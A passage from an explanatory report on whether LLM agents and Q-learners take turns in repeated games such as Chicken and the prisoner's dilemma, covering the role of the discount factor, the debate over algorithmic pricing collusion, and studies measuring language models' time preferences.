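
*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, let agents exchange messages and included Llama 4 Maverick among its models. In the Battle of the Sexes, frequent words in the messages concerned rewards and preferences or expressed approval, such as "good" and "appreciate". Two players who agree to take turns might write this way, but so might a player who thanks its partner for giving way every time. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the sequence of choices.

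### Agents that switch in step

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) did examine the sequence in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They tested Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3, four small open-weight models from earlier generations with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself at a temperature of 0.8, without being told how long the game would last.

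One of the games was Snowdrift, another name for Chicken, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. Two players who take turns average 3 a round, as do two who always cooperate. For players with one round of memory, alternation is a strict equilibrium at every δ below 1.

Without messages, nearly all pairs of Qwen and Granite agents switched their moves in every round. In most of these pairs, both players made the same move and then switched together, so they were not taking turns.

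| Snowdrift without messages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both players switched every round | 583 of 600 | 526 of 599 |
| Of these, switched together | 88.2% | 79.7% |
| Of these, took turns | 11.8% | 20.3% |

Agents that switch together, like the two identical radio devices described earlier, get 3 in one round and 0 in the next. Their average of 1.5 is half of what they would get by taking turns.

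Even the pairs that took turns may have done so by accident. If every agent switched moves each round regardless of what its partner did, a pair would take turns whenever its first moves differed. Only about one Qwen agent in 16 and one Granite agent in nine would have to start with the less common move to produce the shares in the table. This report's calculation ignores differences between the six contexts in which the games were presented.

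Qwen and Granite switched almost as persistently in Harmony, a game in which the same move is best whatever the other player does, which also suggests that the agents weren't responding to incentives. Lorè and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat can't produce joint switching either, because two such players who start with the same move repeat it forever. They suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating their most recent answer. Testing this would require varying how the prompt presents earlier rounds, which they didn't do.

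Letting the agents exchange one-sentence messages before each round mostly stopped the switching. In Snowdrift, the share of moves that differed from the same player's previous move fell from 99.5% to 12.6% for Qwen and from 98.5% to 19.1% for Granite. Mutual cooperation and average payoffs rose across all four games, so messages led mainly to steady cooperation rather than turn-taking. This is sensible in this Snowdrift game, where steady cooperation yields the same average payoff as turn-taking and nobody has to go first. A game with payoffs T = 7, R = 4, P = 0 and S = 2 would be a better test, because alternation would average 4.5 per round and steady cooperation only 4.

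Some of the messages' effect came from the presence of extra text rather than from any agreement between the agents. When the researchers replayed recorded games with different texts in the prompt, the partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points, but an unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated text had about the same effect as the real message. Two agents can use messages to settle who goes first only if the content affects what they do.

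### Planning for later rounds

Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move helped it alternate, but this method has a limit. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that if all players predict the next move and make the best immediate reply, they end up in an equilibrium of the stage game, provided their predictions become accurate. If all players instead infer their partners' whole strategies and choose the best long-run plan against them, they eventually come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

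The second result depends mainly on the partner's actual strategy being among those the agent considers, and on the moves the agent sees eventually ruling out any other strategy that would call for a different plan. Neither condition is guaranteed when the two agents come from different developers.

Kang concludes that looking one round ahead generally fails to sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards. This rules out turn-taking in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who correctly predicts a defection will defect as well, however high δ is. Such agents could still take turns in Chicken or Battle of the Sexes, where yielding is already the best immediate reply.

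The experiments used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model from 2026, and compared three ways of choosing a move:

- The direct version asks the model for a move, with its built-in reasoning switched off.
- The predict-first version asks for the partner's next move and then for the model's own, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4.
- The planning version asks the model to pick the partner's strategy from a list. A program then simulates several possible strategies against it and uses the one that scores best.

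In one of the five games, Promo, the target is for two firms to take turns offering a promotion. Each round, each firm chooses between a regular price, the promotion and a price war, and a firm that breaks the pattern faces two rounds of price war. The only one-shot equilibrium in pure strategies is for both firms to offer the promotion, so in every round of the alternating pattern at least one firm could gain immediately by choosing something else.

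Two copies of the model played each match. Every match lasted at least 200 rounds. After round 200 and each later round, the match continued with probability 0.75, which added three rounds on average. Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 and averaged the results over 20 matches.

| Share of late rounds in Promo | Direct | Predict first | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves fit some equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% |
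| Moves follow the prescribed alternation | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, when agents must learn their payoffs | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |

In the first row, any move pair from the one-shot equilibrium or the alternating pattern counts as a success, so firms that always offered the promotion together would score 100%. In the second row, a round counts as a success only if the right firm offers the promotion in the right round. In the third row, agents saw only their own payoffs, with random noise added, and had to learn as they played which moves were worthwhile.

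The planning agents could clearly carry out an alternating strategy that depends on future rewards, but they didn't have to invent it. The prompt described the pattern, fixed who went first and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. The language model didn't do all the planning either, since a separate program compared the long-run payoffs. As with the algorithms in the previous section, the designer supplied much of what the agents needed.

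The Battle of the Sexes results are harder to interpret because Kang lists both turn-taking and staying with one option as cooperative equilibria of this game. The direct and predict-first versions again scored 0% on the prescribed path, while planning scored 100%. If the prescribed path was turn-taking, a pair that always chose the same option would still have matched it in about half the scored rounds. The 0% scores therefore fit better with agents that settled on one option when the prescribed path was to stay with the other, and they are little evidence of whether the agents could take turns.

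This experiment is consistent with the earlier success of predicting first. GPT-4's partner in the earlier test was already alternating, so GPT-4 could work out when to yield by predicting its partner's move accurately. When both agents predict first, neither has a partner that is already alternating. If each expects the other to repeat its last move, both have reason to keep coordinating on the same option, and neither starts to alternate.

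### Shaping a partner's behavior

An agent that looks further ahead can also choose its moves for their effect on what the other player learns. This is called opponent shaping, and it doesn't necessarily lead to turn-taking. If GPT-4's partner in the Battle of the Sexes had been able to learn, then after enough rounds of GPT-4 choosing only its preferred option, the partner would have done best to give way every time. GPT-4 lost half the rounds by playing this way against a fixed alternator, but it could have scored better against a partner that adapted.

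The incentive is even clearer in Chicken. With the earlier payoffs of 7, 6, 0 and 2, a player that teaches its partner to always swerve gets 7 a round, compared with 4.5 from taking turns. S++ exploited a reinforcement learner in much the same way.

A language model with fixed weights can be shaped only through its prompt, so the shaping should end when a new match starts with an empty record. It could last longer if the developer trained the model on transcripts of its games. If two planning agents each expected the other to give in, both might insist on their preferred outcomes for many rounds, as impatient players do in Lau and Mui's model.

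### A discount factor in the prompt

Researchers can also write δ into the prompt, either as a rule of the game or as an instruction to the model. A statement that the game continues with probability 0.9 after each round describes a rule, and it can be true whatever the model's preferences are. Telling the model to value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of its present value is an instruction. The model doesn't receive the payoffs in either case. Its response shows how it uses the number when choosing a move, which is separate from any preference it shows between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later.

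*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested stated discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a donation game with no fixed end. It studies indirect reciprocity, in which an agent that helps one partner can expect help from others who hear about it through gossip. Cooperation increased with the discount factor in most models, especially those designed for reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025), in its thinking mode, referred to the discount factor in its written reasoning about whether to donate.

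The direction of this effect matches theory. For a fixed pair in a donation game, cooperation requires δ ≥ c/b, so a δ of 0.1 is enough only if the benefit is at least ten times the cost, while at 0.99 almost any benefit above the cost is enough. But the study measured cooperation, not alternation. Taking turns has no advantage in a donation game, and with indirect reciprocity an agent may not meet the same partner again to return the favor.

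Other models have responded to the length of the game in opposite ways. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments in which advanced Gemini and OpenAI models played the prisoner's dilemma, with a set probability that a match would end after each round. When that probability was 75% (δ = 0.25), the Gemini model always defected and the OpenAI model always cooperated. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, steady cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2, so only the Gemini model's response fits the theory.

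The tournament results also give a rough idea of how close Gemini came to taking turns.

| Gemini's move after a one-sided round | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance of ending | Needed for alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after being exploited | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Cooperated after exploiting its partner | 20.2% | 12.8% | 100% |

Gemini almost always took the good turn after a bad one but seldom accepted a bad turn after a good one. If two players both moved at these rates, a one-sided round would be followed immediately by its reverse about 20% of the time when the chance of ending was 10%, and about 13% of the time when it was 25% (own calculation). Alternation would rarely last more than a couple of rounds, even though both values of δ are well above the minimum of 1/4 for these payoffs.

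The wording of a prompt can make the effect of δ hard to isolate. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives a 99% chance of another round, but it also instructs the model to maximize its long-run total payoff and includes a reminder that the model's choices may affect the other player's later decisions. If a model cooperates under this prompt, the 99% chance may have had little effect. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) use a cleaner comparison in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, similar to Dal Bó's with students. They tell the model either that the game continues with probability δ or that it will last a fixed number of rounds.

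*CoopEval* (2026), which tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, found that reputation mechanisms tended to be more effective at lower continuation probabilities. In theory they should be less effective, because a good reputation is worth less when fewer rounds are expected to follow.

GPT-5.2 is the newest proprietary model named in these experiments, but its result concerns cooperation. The clearest evidence on alternation comes from GPT-4, small models from earlier generations, and Qwen 3.5-27B with detailed instructions. This evidence doesn't establish whether the largest models of 2026 would start taking turns on their own.

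Cooperation rates alone can't show whether agents take turns, because they don't include the order of moves. If cooperation rises from 20% to 50% as the discount factor δ increases, the agents may have begun taking turns, or they may only be cooperating more often at random.

Dal Bó's two prisoner's dilemmas would be a sharper test. At δ = 1/2, alternation is an equilibrium in the first game but steady cooperation isn't, and the reverse holds in the second. A model that has only learned to associate a higher δ with more cooperation would probably play both games the same way, while one that works out the incentives could take turns in the first and cooperate steadily in the second. The experimenter could check this by recording who yielded in each round.

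## How patient deployed systems can be

Researchers fix δ in an experiment by writing it into an update rule or a prompt, or by rolling a die after each round to decide whether to continue. Nobody fixes it for two deployed agents that meet repeatedly, so any claim that they will take turns has to assume how patient they are. The patience required varies widely between results. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, alternation is an equilibrium once δ is at least 1/4, and an agent with no time preference meets that threshold if each round has a one-in-four chance of being followed by another. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla report reliable turn-taking among Q-learners at a δ above 0.995, which requires an expected length of more than 200 rounds even if the agents don't discount.

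### How long the interaction lasts

Suppose two agents meet once a day and discount the future at 10% a year. Time preference alone gives a δ of about 0.9997, which is an effective horizon of more than ten years. But if the agents expect only 20 rounds, the continuation probability is 0.95, and multiplying the two gives an overall discount factor of about 0.95.

| Length of a round | Time preference alone | With 20 expected rounds | With 1,000 expected rounds |
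|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 0.99999 | 0.950 | 0.9990 |
| Day | 0.9997 | 0.950 | 0.9987 |
| Week | 0.998 | 0.948 | 0.997 |
| Month | 0.992 | 0.942 | 0.991 |

When both factors are close to 1, their shortfalls from 1 roughly add up, so the larger shortfall dominates. For agents that interact at least daily, this is nearly always the chance that the interaction ends. Several small risks can make that chance significant. If, after each round, the session closes with probability 2%, the partner changes with probability 2%, and a new model replaces one of the agents with probability 1%, the continuation probability falls to 0.95.

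An ending matters only if it breaks the link between yielding now and getting a turn later. Closing a session doesn't break the link if the next session starts from a stored record of whose turn it is. Replacing the model doesn't break it either, if the new version follows the same pattern and the same company still collects the payoffs. But an agent that drops old rounds from its record, or can't tell one partner from another, may lose the link while the session is still running. The relevant number is the chance that the arrangement survives another round, and developers can raise it by keeping records and identifying partners.

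A constant continuation probability also assumes that the agents can't foresee the end. Many sessions have a limit on turns, tokens or money that both agents can see, so the chance of another round may fall as the budget runs out. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gradual decline can undo alternation just as a known last round does. If both agents know when the chance will drop below 1/4 for good, neither will accept a bad turn after that point and, by backward induction, neither will accept one in any earlier round.

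The case for a δ near 1 is much stronger when rounds are short and partners can't easily leave, as with pricing software. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cites a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues (2023) in which prices changed about once an hour. Two neighboring stations that expect to compete for another five years have about 43,800 rounds ahead. If they also discount profits at 10% a year, their δ is about 0.99997. Even a brief radio connection can contain many rounds. A one-minute connection with slots of a hundredth of a second has 6,000 rounds, which gives a δ of about 0.9998.

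By this standard, many simulations assume too little patience. Frick calculates that a δ of 0.99 per half hour implies a yearly factor of around 10⁻⁷⁷, so next year's profits count for almost nothing. A δ of 0.99 would suit a company with a 10% annual discount rate that sets a new price every 38 days, and 0.95 would suit one that reprices about every six months.

Rounds can't be arbitrarily short, though. Frick points out that a pricing period has to last long enough for customers to react and for the resulting profit to become visible. A program that changes its price every second still has to wait for sales before it can learn from the change.

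### What a long horizon costs a learner

An agent that has to learn by trial and error learns slowly when δ is close to 1. In the simplest case, where a Q-learner gets the same reward in the same situation every time, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α(1−δ). This is why a Honey-Jar learner's long-run estimates change so slowly at δ = 0.999.

In a game with many situations, a reward first changes the learner's estimate for the move that led directly to it. The estimate for the previous move changes only when the learner goes through the same sequence again. A consequence n rounds away therefore takes about n passes to reach the estimate for the original move, and each pass carries over only part of it.

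A patient learner also has to distinguish the value of accepting a bad turn from the value of refusing it, and the two are close together relative to their size. One example is a player on its bad turn in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, whose partner uses the one-bit rule that repeats a refused turn. Accepting is worth δT/(1−δ²), because S is 0. Refusing once and then returning to the pattern is worth P plus δ times that amount.

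| δ | Updates to remove 90% of an error (α = 0.1) | Value of accepting | Value of refusing once | Gap as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 229 | 23.7 | 22.3 | 5.8% |
| 0.99 | 2,301 | 248.7 | 247.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.999 | 23,025 | 2,498.7 | 2,497.3 | 0.06% |

As the horizon lengthens, the values grow but the gap between them hardly does, because refusing once delays the pattern by one round however long the game lasts. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply all payoffs by 1−δ to keep the estimates between S and T, but the gap then shrinks from 0.14 at δ = 0.9 to 0.0015 at δ = 0.999, so the comparison is no easier.

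An error that affects both estimates equally is harmless because it leaves their order unchanged. But Q-learning corrects one entry at a time, so the errors usually differ. A learner that has mostly refused its bad turns will have an accurate value for refusing and an outdated one for accepting.

The gap between the values of cooperating and defecting grows if a wrong move has lasting consequences. When both players follow GRIM, a defection ends cooperation for good, and at δ = 0.99 cooperating is worth 300 and defecting 104. A patient learner can hardly confuse these values once it has learned them. Harsh punishments are therefore easier to learn from than mild ones, but they reduce payoffs far more after an accidental defection.

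Random variation in rewards slows learning further. If the reward in the simple example has standard deviation σ, the estimate keeps fluctuating by about σ√(α/(2(1−δ))). When the horizon is ten times longer, α must be ten times smaller to keep these fluctuations the same size. Each change slows the correction of errors tenfold, so learning takes about 100 times as long.

Computer scientists call the amount of experience a learner needs its sample complexity. For a fixed absolute error in the estimates, the standard worst-case bounds for Q-learning grow with roughly the fourth power of the effective horizon. The formula for the fluctuations suggests why. In the worst case, chance also decides which situation comes next, and the values of two situations can differ by an amount that grows with the horizon. A tenfold longer horizon then makes σ ten times larger, which multiplies the required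 experience by another factor of 100. Going from δ = 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times longer, so it could multiply the required experience by 10,000.

Learning in small repeated games usually takes much less time than these bounds suggest. If the partner rarely makes random moves, the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, as in the second column of the table. The learner also only has to work out which of two values is larger, not estimate each one accurately. But the bounds assume a fixed environment, so they don't apply when the partner is also learning.

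### The dispute about pricing algorithms

Economists have argued about learning time mainly in connection with pricing. A seller that keeps its price high resembles a player on its bad turn, because it gives up sales now hoping that its rival will also keep its price high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learners set prices in simulated markets and found that they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the programs punished it for a few periods and then gradually returned to high prices.

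In the baseline version, two sellers each chose from 15 prices and remembered the last round. On average, they made 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competition. But learning took between about 400,000 and several million periods, and even 400,000 periods would last about 46 years if the sellers set one price an hour.

Frick attributes most of the delay to the size of the table and the way Q-learning explores. The long horizon isn't the main reason, since δ was only 0.95. The table has 3,375 entries, and visiting each one 20 times through random moves would take 67,500 periods. Sellers can't learn to cooperate during those periods, because a rival that sets random prices neither rewards restraint nor punishes undercutting. They have to learn it from each other later, once they mostly follow their own estimates.

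In response, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argued in *Artificial Collusion* that these simulations give no reason for alarm. They reduced the game to two prices, where they could work out which strategies punish undercutting, and found that learners didn't systematically reach those strategies. Many of the high prices came from pairs of strategies that weren't collusive equilibria. They also showed that such pairs can produce the same pattern of falling and recovering prices after a forced cut, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the sellers are enforcing a high price.

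The final version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that learning a collusive equilibrium takes far too long to serve the firm's own objective. With δ = 0.95, a profit made after 400,000 periods has a weight of about 10⁻⁸⁹¹¹. A firm with this δ would care mostly about the first few dozen periods, when the program sets nearly all its prices at random. A more patient firm might be willing to wait, but its δ would then differ from the one in the program.

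The same version objects that both firms must start the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and list of prices, and keep using it even though the first alternative rule tested does better. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate this closely.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated the problem of slow learning and, according to den Boer and colleagues, suggested that firms could train their programs in advance, that some markets have very short periods, and that better algorithms might learn faster. Training in advance lets the slow learning happen outside the market, but it requires a simulated rival that behaves like the real one. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), cited by den Boer and colleagues, found that collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to the market.

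Frick tested the suggestion about better algorithms. The learners used neural networks instead of tables, so one observation also changed the estimates for similar prices. They explored less in situations where one price was clearly best. After 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices, 36% of the one-period price cuts Frick tested were unprofitable. The other cuts typically gained a few hundredths of a percent.

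This is a large improvement in speed, but weaker evidence of learned cooperation than the headline suggests. The sellers made only about 30% of the possible extra profit on average. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of price cuts were unprofitable, so the 36% doesn't show a steady move towards enforcing high prices. The share of unprofitable cuts also depends on the δ of 0.95, which Frick used for this test but not for training, and more of the cuts would be profitable for a less patient seller.

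Faster learning can also change what agents learn. den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which learners also updated the values of prices they hadn't charged, by working out what those prices would have earned. They learned faster and ended up with competitive prices. Another method Frick tried reached over 80% of the extra profit in about 5,000 periods, but the sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did. A rival could easily have exploited them, just as it could exploit an agent that always yields in a turn-taking game.

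Some evidence from real markets points the other way. In the German study, as Frick reports it, margins rose by almost a third after neighboring competing stations both adopted pricing software, and didn't change significantly when only one did. The rise took about two years, or some 17,500 hourly periods, far fewer than the Q-learners needed. But the stations' software may have been quite different from Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in actual pricing.

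*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a theoretical lower bound on the probability that Q-learners with limited experimentation will reach prices above the competitive level, but this doesn't resolve the objection about time. In 2026, Martucci and colleagues still describe algorithmic collusion as an open question in both theory and practice.

The objection about time is strong for gas stations but much weaker for machines that get feedback quickly. Two radio devices using slots of a hundredth of a second could complete a million rounds in less than three hours, while pricing programs that update hourly would need more than a century. The devices would still have to stay partners that long, and even a 50% chance of playing 100,000 rounds together requires a continuation probability of about 0.999993. Agents that change partners sooner must have learned to take turns before they meet.

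### The δ in a training configuration

Programmers choose a learning program's δ for several reasons, only one of which is the eventual user's patience. Freire and colleagues set it to 0.40 because that matched human behavior. Frick notes that a δ very close to 1 makes Q-table entries large enough to cause numerical problems.

Frick's learners have no δ. They maximize their average reward per period over an unlimited future, and they rate a move by how far the rewards that follow it exceed that average. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, alternation averages 2.5. Refusing a bad turn once yields 1 and delays all later rewards by one round, for a loss of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The gaps in the earlier table approach 1.5 as δ rises. Such a learner is as patient as an agent can be, even though its owner may discount at 10% a year and replace it within months.

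Even a deliberately chosen δ may not describe the trained agent. Suppose a learner's estimates start at zero and every update replaces the old value completely. After each estimate has been updated 50 times, the estimates can include at most 50 rounds of rewards. The agent then acts as if the game had 50 rounds left, even if its δ is set to 0.999.

After training, the agent is a table or a network that assigns a move to each situation, and δ is no longer used. An agent trained on endless matches at δ = 0.99 will keep accepting bad turns in a match that is almost certain to end after the current round, unless it can observe that the match is about to end. The company that deploys the agent may also select for a different degree of patience. If it trains 100 agents and keeps the one that earned the most over a year, it favors behavior that earns the most within a year, whatever δ the programmer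 used.

In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes a response or carries out a task, a grader or automatic test scores the result, and training gives every token equal credit for the score. This amounts to δ = 1 from one token to the next. But the episode ends with the task, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the score.

A practical reason not to discount each token is that a model that reasoned at length before each move would get less credit for later rounds than one that answered at once. If a round of a game took 500 tokens, a δ of 0.999 per token would be equivalent to 0.61 per round, and a δ of 0.99 per token to less than 0.01.

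Whether such training can reward turn-taking depends on how much of the game fits into one episode. The following table assumes a partner that reciprocates in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| What one episode contains | Weight of the next round | What training rewards on a bad turn |
|---|---|---|
| A single round | 0 | Refusing |
| A match that may end after any round | The continuation probability | Accepting, if that probability is at least 1/4 |
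| A match of exactly ten rounds | 1, then 0 after the last round | Accepting at first, refusing in the last round |

The same training method can therefore favor complete patience or none. A model that has learned to work through a long task without taking shortcuts has learned to wait for rewards within that task. But if no training episode contained a sacrifice in one task that led to a reward in another, training gave the model no reason to yield to a partner it will meet again tomorrow.

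Developers first train a language model to predict human text, an objective with no payoffs to discount. The text describes people who keep their promises over decades and people who take what they can get today. The model may act like either in a given match, and we cannot determine which from any discount factor δ in its configuration.

### Measured time preferences of language models

A model's configuration doesn't show how patient it is, so researchers have tried asking the model. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) told 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount later. The delays were one month, six months, one year and five years, and the later amount rose in small steps, for example from $101 to $120 for a delay of one year. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and then fitted an annual interest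 rate to each model's choices.

| Model | Implied annual interest rate | Consistency of choices (1 = perfect) | δ for a delay of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.9999 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 0.9997 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

The last column is this report's own conversion. The top and bottom rows show the range across all 16 models, the latest of which was released in November 2025. Adding a user's name to the prompt made almost no difference to the rate. Across 36 names and six models, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. When Fish and colleagues specified which interest rate to apply, the models they tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so bad arithmetic alone doesn't explain the results.

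Other questions produce very different discount rates. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire that psychologists developed for people, with 27 choices between a smaller amount soon and a larger one later. The questionnaire assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of D days is worth 1/(1+kD) of its immediate value. People had a k of about 0.013, and the models' values were between a third and an eighth of that.

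The models were therefore more patient than people, but much less patient than *EconEvals* suggests. If k is a daily rate, as is usual for this questionnaire, $100 in a year would be worth about $39 to $63 to them now. At the rates in the table above, it would be worth about $90 to $96. The two studies tested different models with different questions, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap. But a gap this large is a reason not to treat either figure as a fixed property of language models.

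Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that a stable preference doesn't guarantee sensible choices. They offered Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and gave a deadline that only the first option could meet. The model chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of its position in the prompt. Of the 29 other models they tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and models from the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

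Patience can also change without retraining. By adding a pattern to the small model's internal activations, Rios-Sialer and colleagues multiplied its odds of favoring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) reports that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

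In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach. They asked models to choose between many pairs of states of the world, drawn from 500 outcomes, and used the choices to fit a numerical value to each outcome. The largest models were fairly consistent, with circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Fish and colleagues interpret this work as suggesting hyperbolic discounting. If that is right, no single δ describes these models, because a hyperbolic discounter is impatient about short delays and increasingly patient about long ones.

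None of these measurements gives the δ that matters in repeated play. In *EconEvals*, the model chooses on behalf of a user. A good financial adviser would recommend waiting whenever the later amount beats the return on a savings account, however impatient the adviser is personally. Rates of 4% to 11% resemble the returns and borrowing costs discussed in ordinary financial writing, so the models may just be applying what they have read.

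In these questions, the money is also certain to arrive on a date stated in the prompt. A player that accepts a bad turn has no guarantee of a good one later, as the teachers in Hong Kong found. It may therefore refuse even if it doesn't discount the future at all, and an observer who saw only the refusal could mistake distrust for impatience.

Finally, delays in the questions are in months and years, while delays in a game are in rounds. Ten rounds that take a second involve almost no delay, so even a very impatient investor should be willing to wait. The measured differences hardly matter with daily rounds either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's implied interest rate is three times that of GPT-5 mini, but with an expected game length of 20 rounds, their δ values are 0.9497 and 0.9499.
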